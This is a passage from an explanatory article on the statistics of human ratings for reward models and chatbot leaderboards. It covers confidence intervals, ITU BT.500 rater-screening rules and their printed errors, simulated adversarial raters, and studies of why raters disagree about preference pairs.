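These figures also limit how well a reward model can appear to perform. If developers test it against single labels, and raters pick the majority's choice 65% of the time, even a model that always knew the majority's choice would score 65%. Pieper and Voran derive the equivalent limit for programs that predict video and speech ratings:

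best possible correlation = √(V / (V + S²/N))

where V is the variance of the true scores. With V = 1 and S² = 0.64, a perfect program would reach a correlation of 0.78 with single ratings, 0.96 with averages of eight and 0.99 with averages of 24. A developer who tests a reward model on single labels may therefore mistake noise in the test for errors by the model.

### More items or more raters per item

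A developer with a budget of 900 judgements could collect one on each of 900 prompts or 15 on each of 60 prompts. The better choice depends on what the developer wants to estimate.

For an overall win rate, spreading the judgements out is better. Suppose that raters prefer a new model's response to the old one's 60% of the time on average, but this share varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Repeated votes on one prompt average out the differences between raters but not the luck involved in choosing the prompt. The 95% intervals would be:

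| Prompts | Votes per prompt | Interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | ±3.2 points |
| 300 | 3 | ±3.7 points |
| 60 | 15 | ±5.8 points |

Real ratings support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) tested whether repeating an evaluation would put systems in the same order. For the same total number of ratings, rankings were consistently more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice. The researchers had only three ratings per item, so the result provides little evidence about large panels.

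Pinson notes that a speech test often has only six or eight listeners per recording, because the experimenter averages over all the recordings from one system. In one of her datasets, eight people rated each recording, but each condition received 512 ratings.

Collecting one label per pair can be efficient for training, because correct labels on similar pairs can offset a mistaken one. A majority vote of three would make each label more reliable, but the same number of votes would cover only a third as many pairs. The majority label would also hide whether the vote was unanimous or two to one, unless the developer kept the individual votes.

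The case for more raters per item is strongest when the developer wants to know how people's answers are split. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated the choice between more raters per item and more items, using the patterns of answers in five datasets, including comments rated for toxicity and chatbot conversations rated for safety. They simulated one model that answered just as the raters did and another whose answers contained 30% noise. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could distinguish the two models at the 5% significance level.

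They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy checks whether a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation compares the full split, so it would penalise a model that answered "toxic" 90% of the time when only 60% of raters did. The two measures led to very different designs:

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
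|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job transitions | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that adding raters is often more effective than adding items. But in the table's designs, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments at 120 raters per item, and 250 ratings cover a single tweet at 240 per item, which is too little for a developer to judge a model on. Such a small test works in the simulation partly because the worse model has the same proportion of noise on every item, whereas a real model may fail on some subjects and do well on others. The researchers acknowledge that they did not collect new data to check the results because it was beyond their budget.

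In the simulations, confidence intervals for total variation were also narrowest with small panels, between one and eight raters per item across the five datasets, although the significance tests favoured 40 to 240. The simulations show that the design should depend on the measure, but the very large panels in the table are not a recommendation for real tests.

A developer cannot correct a bias that raters share, such as a preference for longer responses, by collecting more labels, whether that means labeling more pairs once each or asking more raters from the same pool about each pair.

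A single label per pair also cannot show which pairs raters disagree on, and even a plurality label can hide disagreement. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives the example of two comments with the same plurality label, although raters lean much more clearly towards "toxic" for one of them. What disagreement means and whether developers should preserve it are separate questions, but developers need repeated labels to study it.

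Having several raters label the same small part of the dataset would fill much of this gap. With 10,000 judgements, a developer could label 8,500 pairs once and have 15 raters judge each of another 100. Those 100 pairs would show how often raters disagree and what kinds of prompt divide them, though not which of the other 8,500 pairs are contested. Even two labels per pair would give a rough measure of noise. If raters each pick the majority's choice 65% of the time, two of them will agree on only 54.5% of pairs (0.65² + 0.35²), barely more than chance.

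Developers can also use a pilot study to decide how to balance items against raters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores into parts due to models, items and raters, plus a remainder. The developer should add more items or more raters, depending on which causes most of the unwanted variation.

### Intervals on model leaderboards

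A model leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between pairs of responses. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, members of the public write a prompt and choose between answers from two unnamed models. Its developers fit a Bradley–Terry score to each model, using all the votes at once. Since visitors write their own prompts, most pairs of responses get a single vote.

The simplest way to put an interval on these scores is the bootstrap. From a million votes, a computer draws a million at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates every model's score from this new set and repeats the process many times. A model's interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of its scores. Chatbot Arena used this method at first. In 2024 its developers described a faster formula, the sandwich estimator, which remains valid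 even if the Bradley–Terry formula does not describe the votes exactly.

Suppose model A beats model B in 550 of 1,000 votes, or 55%, with an interval of ±3.1 percentage points. In Bradley–Terry terms, A leads by 0.20 ± 0.12. Leaderboards often multiply these scores by about 174, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, A leads by 35 ± 22 points. The interval excludes zero, so A appears to be better.

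This calculation assumes that the 1,000 votes are independent, as do the bootstrap and the sandwich estimator in their ordinary forms. But one visitor may cast many votes, and someone who likes short answers will favour the same model repeatedly. If each visitor casts m votes and the correlation between two votes by the same visitor is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 100 visitors casting ten votes each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 1,000 votes then contain as much information as 357 independent ones. The interval widens from ±3.1 to ±5.2 points and includes 50%, so A's lead is no longer significant.

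Repeated prompts have the same effect. In the earlier example with 15 votes on each of 60 prompts, an analyst who treated all 900 votes as independent would report an error bar of ±3.2 points instead of ±5.8. The bootstrap can allow for either kind of dependence by resampling all the votes from a visitor or on a prompt together, instead of one vote at a time. Resampling by visitor requires records of who cast each vote, which a public dataset may leave out.

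Accounting for the same person rating several items can also change how many raters an evaluation needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that did and did not track each rater across items. Tracking raters made statistical significance harder to reach and required a larger budget. For one measure of error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot safety conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments.

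A leaderboard of 100 models also involves 4,950 pairwise comparisons, so some models will appear to differ by luck even if every interval is correct. Chatbot Arena's developers proposed widening the intervals to account for this before ranking the models. Models whose scores are too close to separate can then share a rank, so that a lead of a few points doesn't look like a real difference.

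## How are unreliable raters found?

The confidence intervals calculated so far give careless and careful raters' scores equal weight. To find unreliable raters, broadcast engineers check each rater's eyesight before a test and examine each rater's scores afterwards. The second step is called post-screening.

ITU recommends checking raters' vision before the test with an eye chart of letters or broken rings and a set of colour-vision plates. Raters may wear glasses. The ten-environment experiment showed that colour-blind raters can still agree well with their panel. An eye chart also cannot identify raters who have misunderstood the instructions. The nearest equivalent for text is a test of reading or subject knowledge, which also measures only what a rater is able to do.

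BT.500 has three main post-screening methods. The kurtosis rule and the correlation rule either keep a rater or remove all of that rater's scores. The third, an iterative method, keeps everyone but gives erratic raters less weight. If an analyst removes anyone, ITU asks for the mean scores and confidence intervals before and after the removal.

### The kurtosis rule

This rule counts how often a rater's score is far from the panel's mean. The analyst works through the items one at a time:

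1. Calculate the mean and the standard deviation S of the panel's scores for the item.
2. Calculate the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the scores' distances from the mean, divided by the square of their average squared distance. It is 3 for a normal curve and higher when a few extreme scores cause most of the spread.
3. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, count any score at least 2 × S from the mean as an outlier. Otherwise, count only scores at least √20 × S away, or about 4.47 × S.
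4. Add each outlier to the rater's total of high outliers, P, or low outliers, Q.

The analyst then removes a rater who meets both of these conditions:

(P + Q) / (number of scores) > 5%  and  |P − Q| / (P + Q) < 30%

Both distances in step 3 correspond to about 5% of scores. About 5% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, and at most 5% of any distribution lies √20 or more standard deviations from the mean.

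Suppose a rater has scored 100 items, with 4 high outliers and 3 low ones. Outliers make up 7% of the scores and the imbalance is 1/7, or 14%, so the rater is rejected. A rater with 7 high outliers and no low ones also has 7% outliers, but the imbalance is 100%, so that rater is kept. This is because a generous rater raises all the scores by a similar amount, which preserves the differences between codecs. A rater who scores some items far too high and others far too low obscures those differences.

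The ITU says to apply the rule only once per experiment, and only to small panels (fewer than 20 raters, for example) of all non-experts. Removing a rater usually shrinks S, so a second round could reject raters who were within the limits in the first.

In panels that small, however, no score can reach the √20 threshold. With N raters, a score can be at most (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the mean, which is 3.6 for 15 raters and doesn't reach √20 until there are 22. If 14 of 15 raters give a clip a 5 and one gives it a 1, the kurtosis is 13, so the wider threshold applies and the 1 doesn't count as an outlier. If the panel instead gives two 5s, six 4s, five 3s, one 2 and one 1, the kurtosis is 3.2, so the narrower threshold applies and the 1 does count, even though it is closer to the mean than the 1 in the first example.

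The imbalance condition can also prevent an unreliable rater from being removed. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, applied the rule to a Netflix dataset in which a software fault had shuffled four raters' scores among the videos. More than 5% of each of these raters' scores were outliers, but one rater's outliers were too one-sided, so the rule removed only the other three.

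The ITU sometimes excludes one-sided raters. When raters move a slider continuously during a programme, the analyst first removes anyone who scores far above the average, or far below it, in more than 20% of the time windows. The analyst then corrects for each remaining rater's general level and looks for erratic scores.

### The correlation rule

ITU describes the correlation rule as simpler to apply. The analyst calculates the Pearson and Spearman correlations between each rater's scores and the panel's mean scores. Pearson measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, while Spearman uses only the order of the items. The lower of the two is the rater's r. The cut-off is the lower of a fixed limit and the panel's average r minus one standard deviation. The fixed limit is 0.7 for single-stimulus ratings and the impairment scale, and 0.85 for the continuous quality scale.

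In a single-stimulus test where r averages 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the cut-off is 0.7. If r averages 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the cut-off drops to 0.62, one standard deviation below the average. The lower cut-off stops the rule from removing half the panel when a test is hard. But if the values of r follow a bell curve, about 16% of raters will be more than one standard deviation below the average, so the rule would remove about that share of the second panel even if nobody had been careless.

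A rater's strictness doesn't affect r, but a narrow range of quality among the items lowers it, just as it lowers the correlation between two laboratories. If the standard deviation of the items' true scores falls from 1 grade to 0.5, a typical rater's expected correlation with those scores falls from 0.78 to 0.53. A fixed minimum r could therefore reject reliable raters when the systems being compared are similar.

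### The iterative method

The iterative method separates two kinds of error. Rater bias is a constant tendency to score high or low, and rater inconsistency is the random scatter that remains after removing the bias. *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019) traces this idea to Lucjan Janowski and Margaret Pinson, who proposed the bias term in 2014 and a separate scatter for each rater in 2015. Li and colleagues built a simpler version of their model into an algorithm, which ITU includes in BT.500 for difficult conditions such as crowdsourcing and tests spread over several laboratories. It works as follows:

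1. Average the scores for each item.
2. For each rater, average the differences between the rater's scores and the item averages. This is the rater's bias.
3. Subtract the item average and the rater's bias from each score. The standard deviation of a rater's remainders is that rater's inconsistency, σ.
4. Recalculate each item's score as a weighted average of the bias-corrected scores, giving each rater a weight of 1/σ².
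5. Recalculate the biases and repeat from step 3 until the item scores stop changing.

A rater with a σ of 0.5 counts nine times as much as a rater with a σ of 1.5, because (1.5/0.5)² = 9. This weighting gives the smallest expected error. A plain average of those two raters has a standard error of 0.79, higher than the 0.5 from the steadier rater alone. The weighted average has a standard error of 0.47, so even the erratic rater's scores help a little.

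The method cannot detect a bias that the whole panel shares. If every item's true quality were half a grade higher and every rater's bias half a grade lower, the predicted scores would be the same. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (Li and Bampis, 2016) shows that even 6,000 scores, from 30 raters on 200 videos, leave the equations one short of a unique solution. Li and colleagues supply the missing equation by assuming that the biases average zero.

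Raters can score different sets of items, but the sets must overlap. If ten raters grade only football clips and ten others grade only interviews, there is no way to tell from the scores whether the interviews were better or their raters were more generous.

The football and interview test from the first section, with five raters and four items, shows both how the weights work and how they can go wrong:

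| Rater | Bias | Inconsistency | Weight, 1st pass | Weight, 2nd pass | Weight, 3rd pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | 0.22 | 33% | 45% | 50% |
| 2 | +0.30 | 0.50 | 7% | 2% | under 1% |
| 3 | −0.45 | 0.30 | 19% | 6% | under 1% |
| 4 | −0.70 | 0.22 | 33% | 45% | 50% |
| 5 | +0.55 | 0.43 | 9% | 3% | under 1% |

Rater 4 scored every item exactly one grade below rater 1, so their scores are identical once their biases are removed. Each pass moves the item scores towards these two raters, which makes the two look more consistent and increases their weight again. The final scores are 1.7, 3.7, 3.7 and 4.7, and the other three raters barely affect them. Four items are far too few for this method, and exact agreement is much less likely over a hundred items. But a preference dataset in which raters share only a few items could have the same problem.

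### Errors in the printed formulas

BT.500 gives the iterative method both as equations and as a Python program. The program agrees with Li and colleagues' algorithm, but the printed equations differ from it in four places:

- **Inconsistency.** The equation contains the raw score where the remainder from step 3 belongs. It would therefore measure how high a rater's scores are instead of how much they scatter. In the example above, rater 4 would get twice rater 5's weight just for being strict.
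- **Bias.** The instruction for updating the biases refers to equation 12, which is the Spearman correlation. The right one is equation 14.
- **Stopping.** The stopping condition has no threshold. The program stops when the overall change in the item scores is below 0.00000001.
- **Confidence interval.** The equation for each item's standard deviation already divides by √N, and the text then sends the reader to a formula that divides by √N again. With 15 raters, an interval of ±0.40 would shrink to ±0.10.

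Anyone implementing the method should therefore follow the program.

### Tests with shuffled scores

Li and colleagues compared the iterative method with plain averages, the kurtosis rule, and the kurtosis rule after removing each rater's bias. The iterative method fitted the scores best on all 22 public datasets they tested, by a measure that penalises extra parameters. It also gave the narrowest confidence intervals, but the formula for its intervals assumes that the model is correct. The kurtosis rule sometimes widened the intervals because it removed raters. In one dataset, the average interval width rose from 0.50 to 0.61.

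A narrow interval is useful only if it contains the true score as often as it should. In simulations based on these datasets, the new intervals usually contained it about 93% or 94% of the time. The exception was a dataset whose intervals were about twice as wide as most, which suggests a very small panel. For that dataset, the narrowest intervals contained the true score only 68% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the wider kind in BT.500 and 92% for those from plain averages. The iterative method may therefore produce intervals that are too narrow when there are few raters.

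Li and colleagues also shuffled some raters' scores and measured how far each method's results moved. As they shuffled more raters' scores, the iterative method's results moved much less than the others'. It also did better when they shuffled only part of a rater's scores, because it could still use the rest. The earlier version by Li and Bampis had the same advantage when they shuffled all of a rater's scores. It lost that advantage when they replaced individual scores at random throughout the panel, because no rater stands out as less reliable when errors are spread evenly.

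The kurtosis rule, bias removal and the iterative method gave very similar scores on a laboratory dataset, but their scores diverged in Netflix's crowdsourced tests. The larger of these tests had 1,859 clips with about 290 votes each. The iterative method's scores changed least when Li and colleagues used only a tenth of the votes.

### An adversarial stress test

Stable scores can still be inaccurate. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, Saupe (2025) simulated 250 panels, each with 30 honest raters, 20 images and known true scores. One of the rules tested, from the 2023 edition of P.910, repeatedly removes the rater with the lowest correlation until everyone left reaches 0.75. When five raters who clicked at random joined each panel, this rule gave the most stable but least accurate scores. It had removed many honest raters both before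 and after the random ones joined.

Saupe then replaced the random raters with five attackers. For each panel and screening method, a program tried 45,000 sets of ratings, combining and altering the most damaging ones to push the final scores as far as possible from the truth. Without attackers, plain averages had a typical error of 0.115 of a grade.

| Method | Error with five random raters | Error with five attackers |
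|---|---|---|
| Iterative method (BT.500) | 0.124 | 0.351 |
| Correlation rule (BT.500) | 0.129 | 0.432 |
| Kurtosis rule (BT.500) | 0.143 | 0.373 |
| Repeated correlation rule (P.910) | 0.287 | 1.582 |
| No screening | not reported | 0.372 |
| Average distance from the mean | not reported | 0.212 |

None of ITU's rules for removing raters did better than no screening. The kurtosis rule caught none of the attackers. BT.500's correlation rule missed 97% of them and removed 23% of the honest raters, while P.910's rule removed 93% of the honest raters. Saupe notes that P.910's limit of 0.75 was meant for entertainment video and that a lower one might have worked better on these image ratings.

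The last row gives Saupe's own rule. The analyst calculates how many standard deviations each of a rater's scores is from the item's mean, ignores the sign, and removes the rater if the average exceeds 1. An ordinary rater would average about 0.8. Saupe chose the limit of 1 informally, so it needs testing on other data.

The iterative method failed more severely when raters used a continuous scale. In 245 of the 250 panels, a single attacker ended up with all the weight, through the same feedback as in the five-rater football example. Saupe suggests investigating limits on the weights. The simplest would be a minimum σ. With a minimum of 0.5, all five raters in the football example would have equal weight.

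The attack program knew the true scores and could try thousands of combinations, which no ordinary careless rater can do. Random clicking is a more realistic threat, and the iterative method handled it well, though it probably helped that the simulated honest raters followed the model the method assumes. For a crowd of mostly honest raters, the iterative method with a minimum σ looks like the best of ITU's options.

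### Carelessness or a different opinion

All three of BT.500's methods compare a rater with the panel, so an unusual opinion can look like carelessness. Having people rate the same clips more than once helps to tell the two apart. For *CGVQM+D* (2025), Jindal, Sadaka and colleagues had 20 people rate 80 clips of computer graphics three times each, in random order. Two raters agreed poorly with the others, and only one of them gave similar scores each time. Jindal and colleagues excluded only the inconsistent rater, whose average distance from the group also failed a standard outlier test, and weighted the rest using Li and colleagues' method. The repetition tripled the number of ratings, and each person needed 60 to 90 minutes.

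Jenadeleh and colleagues used a similar check for comparisons in a study of compressed images. They showed each pair of images in both left–right arrangements and gave every batch of answers two scores. The accuracy score measured how often the rater chose the image with the lower bit rate as the more distorted. The consistency score gave 1 for matching answers to a mirrored pair, 0.375 if the rater was unsure only once, and 0 for contradictory answers. Both scores gave more weight to pairs with larger differences in distortion. The researchers then used an algorithm to find the cut-off that best divided the batches into good and bad groups.

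The share of batches flagged depended heavily on how hard the task was. Some raters saw the original images, while others saw enlarged versions with exaggerated, flickering distortions. The algorithm flagged 51 of the 98 batches for the original images (52%) but only 46 of the 600 for the exaggerated versions (8%). A further check restored two batches for the original images and removed four more for the exaggerated versions.

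The two tasks had different participants, so the ordinary task may have attracted more careless people. More likely, honest raters had to guess when they could see no difference, which lowered both of their scores. The algorithm also divides batches into two groups even if all the raters are equally careful. Screening on hard items can therefore remove half the data without showing that half the raters were unreliable. Many pairs of chatbot responses are just as hard to tell apart, so a developer should screen raters on pairs with a clear difference.

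### Repeated, reversed and known-answer pairs

The kurtosis rule does not carry over to preference labels, because a choice between two responses cannot be far from the mean in the way that a grade can. Differences in strictness also disappear, as in any comparison. What remains is inattention, along with habits such as always choosing the first response or the longer one. Three checks together can tell these apart:

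| Rater's behaviour | Same choice when a pair repeats | Same choice when the order reverses | Correct on known-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first response | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last column assumes that the better response comes first in half of the known-answer pairs and is longer in half of them. Repeating a pair in the same order cannot identify a rater who always picks the first response, so it is better to reverse the order. Only known-answer pairs can identify a rater who always picks the longer response. These should be pairs on which nearly everyone would agree, because otherwise the developer will screen out people for holding a minority view.

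A small number of checks is enough to catch most raters who guess. Suppose a developer shows 20 pairs a second time in reversed order and requires a rater to prefer the same response in at least 15 of them. About 2% of guessers would pass, and about 1% of raters who normally match 90% of the time would fail. If the developer instead used ten pairs with known answers and required eight correct, about 5% of guessers would pass, and about 1% of raters who are normally right 95% of the time would fail.

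Twenty pairs are too few to rank the raters who pass. If a rater matches on 18 of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is 70% to 97%, which covers both mediocre and excellent raters. A developer who wants to weight raters needs more evidence, which can come from the ordinary labels.

### A reliability term for each rater

Li and Bampis suggested extending their model to comparisons, and Saupe plans to extend the stress test to them. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only one extra number per rater, k:

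P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (rA − rB)))

A typical rater has a k of 1, which gives the ordinary formula, so they choose A 73% of the time when the gap is one point. At the same gap, a rater with a k of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, one with a k of 0.25 chooses A 56% of the time, and one with a k of 0 is guessing. A negative k means that the rater tends to choose the worse response, perhaps because they mixed up the buttons.

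In training, a low k reduces the effect of a rater's mistakes. Suppose a rater chooses a response that the reward model scores three points below the other. The gradient on each score is 0.95 if k is 1, but only 0.17 if k is 0.25. When two responses are nearly equal, the information in a label is proportional to k², so a rater with three times the k counts nine times as much, as does a rater with a third of the scatter in the iterative method.

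A developer can also add a number c to k × (rA − rB) when A comes first and subtract it when B comes first. Here c measures the rater's preference for the first position, and it takes the place of the video model's bias term. To estimate c, the developer needs a record of the order in which each rater saw the responses.

The scores and the values of k must be estimated together, which creates the same two problems as in the video model. First, doubling every score and halving every k leaves the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the average k, usually at 1. Second, if all of a rater's choices agree with the current scores, the best-fitting k is infinite. An upper limit on k prevents this, as does a penalty for moving far from 1. The penalty matters most for raters with few labels.

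A simpler option is to leave the reward model unchanged and look at each rater's average penalty. On a pair with a gap of 1, a typical rater's expected penalty is 0.58 and a guesser's is 0.81. With a gap of 3, the figures are 0.19 and 1.55, so the clearest pairs are the most useful for finding careless raters, as in the image study. The developer should calculate the penalties with a model that has not trained on that rater's labels, because a model that has may have learned to reproduce the rater's mistakes.

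### What the developer has to record

The main obstacle is usually that each pair has only one label, so a developer can judge a rater's reliability only by comparing the rater's choices with the reward model's predictions. A rater who received harder prompts would then look careless. Assigning prompts at random solves that problem, but a rater who notices factual errors that the reward model misses would still get a low k. Removing raters with a low k could therefore discard the labels that would most improve the reward model.

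The developer can check a rater without relying on the reward model by comparing the rater's choices with the majority choice of the other raters who judged the same pairs. If a rater agrees with the majority on 80% of shared pairs, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points with 50 pairs and about ±5.5 with 200. Every rater should see the same shared pairs, or sets that overlap enough to link all the raters.

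| Check | What to record | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs | Rater, order of responses | Pairs that the same rater sees twice |
| Known-answer pairs | Rater, agreed answer | Pairs with a clear winner |
| Agreement with other raters | Rater | Pairs that several raters judge |
| Bradley–Terry with a k for each rater | Rater, and order if estimating c | Overlapping pairs, or a reward model that links different pairs |

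For a rater who labels 1,000 pairs, 20 reversed pairs, 10 known-answer pairs and 50 shared pairs would take up 8% of the work. The shared pairs can also go into the training data. Every check in the table requires the developer to know which labels came from the same rater, so none of them can be run on a dataset published without rater identifiers. An arbitrary number is enough to identify each rater without revealing a name.

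## Is the panel's average the right answer?

BT.500's screening rules work only if the panel is right. ITU defines an item's "true" mean score as the one a very large number of raters would give it, so the panel is right by definition. This makes sense for pictures, since a broadcaster has no reason to fix a fault that viewers can't see. With preference labels, raters may have no common score for an average to estimate, or they may agree on one that is wrong.

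### The same score from agreement and from a split

Suppose 20 people rate two chatbot responses on the five-grade scale. The columns headed 1 to 5 show how many people gave each grade:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | MOS | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.56 | ±0.25 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3.0 | 1.89 | ±0.83 |

Raters agree that A is mediocre. Half of them like B and half dislike it, so its score is 3 even though nobody gave it a 3. B's confidence interval is wider than A's, but it measures uncertainty about the average, so it would shrink to ±0.08 with 2,000 raters. The constant *a*, which relates the spread of ratings to the MOS, does reveal the split. It is 0.08 for A and 0.89 for B, far above the 0.25 at which Hoßfeld and colleagues advise checking a test's design.

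Choices between two responses can hide a split between raters too. If 60% of choices favour the longer response, each rater may have a 60% chance of choosing it, or 60% of raters may always choose the longer response and 40% never. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.41 in both cases. Showing the same raters the pair again would distinguish the two cases, because they would repeat their choice 52% of the time in the first and 100% in the second.

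A broadcaster sends everyone the same picture, so an average is a reasonable basis for choosing a codec. A chatbot, however, could give short answers to the people who want them. If a developer trains it on the 60–40 labels without recording who prefers what, training will favour long answers for everybody, including the 40% of users who prefer short ones.

### Why raters disagree

Known-answer pairs will catch careless raters, but other raters are careful and interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, encouraging. Each rater's answers are consistent, and the disagreement between raters should shrink once the instructions specify which meaning applies. The ITU lets experimenters define quality as a set of specific attributes, which serves the same purpose.

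Raters who differ in taste or values each answer consistently, but clearer instructions won't make them agree. By contrast, a rater who has no opinion about a pair changes sides when it is repeated, while still answering clear pairs reliably.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. On 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. HelpSteer2's original public release left out the items with high disagreement, so anyone training on it would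 have seen less disagreement than the raters recorded.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes, often several to one pair. These were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
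| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and either could suit somebody.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. They also sampled only pairs on which raters disagreed. Many pairs of responses differ in length, so without a sample of pairs on which raters agreed, we can't tell how often length caused the disagreement. And since different people judged each pair, a lasting taste would look the same as a passing guess. The study still shows that raters usually had something reasonable to disagree about,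 which is a good reason not to treat every dissenting label as an error.

### Reward models that predict a split

Ordinary reward models handle these splits badly. Zhang and colleagues trained several from Meta's small Llama-3-8B model and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most raters called a tie. When raters had strong and opposite preferences, the gap was 1.34, closer to a clear win than to a tie.

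Their alternative predicts a mean and a spread for each response's score, so the difference between two responses' scores follows a bell curve. The area under the curve between −0.5 and 0.5 is the probability that a rater calls a tie. The area from 0.5 to 1.5 is the probability of a slight preference for A, and the area above 1.5 is the probability of a strong one. The matching areas below −0.5 are the probabilities for B.

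Suppose A leads by 1 point on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 31% of raters strongly prefer A and fewer than 1% strongly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 43% and 20%. A single-score model would give A the same lead in both cases.

For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model to predict what share of raters would give each grade from 1 to 5. The "split detection" columns below give the probability that a model ranks a random strongly split pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so 0.5 is guessing:

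| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: split detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: split detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Share of each grade | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Training on every label did not help the Bradley–Terry models, since they cannot represent a split between raters. Models that predict a spread were no less accurate, but they still detect splits only modestly better than guessing. They could help a developer choose which pairs to send to more raters, but they are too weak to replace those raters.

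Even weak detection can expose problems in a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues applied the grade-predicting model to WildBench, in which a separate language model judges answers to real users' prompts, and read the 50 prompts predicted to be most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to refuse, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. In six others, the prompt was ambiguous and one answer asked the user to clarify. The judge preferred the other answer in five of those six. A developer who trained a model to ask for clarification would lose points for a policy that many users may like.

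### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Predicting how raters will split assumes that they have preferences. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should test this assumption before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on six decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when asked for one, so wording and order affect the answer.

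Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types. They illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored exactly the same prompt and response, from the same model, at least 15 points apart:

| Type | Example, with one person's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
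| Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion on the spot | A non-committal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the rater is confused or inattentive | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, here not yet settled | A response agreeing with the user's view of insurrection leaders: 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

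The counts cover only contradictory ratings, so they don't show what share of all labels was given without a real opinion. The classification also depends on how the researchers interpreted the content. They called the greeting a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain such different scores. But the rater might have scored the greeting relative to whatever came before it, a contextual effect also found in video tests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

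They also report that the typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of pairs with similar prompts. This figure probably overstates inconsistency, because similar prompts can receive different responses. Of the 136 contradictory pairs they examined further, only 65 had identical responses, so different scores may have been reasonable for the rest.

Their second test used *PluriHarms*, a dataset with far more ratings per item. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. To create the prompts, they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and then selected mostly borderline ones. Raters disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm.

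Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this set and judged three of them to be the same request in different words. On those three, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 apart. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

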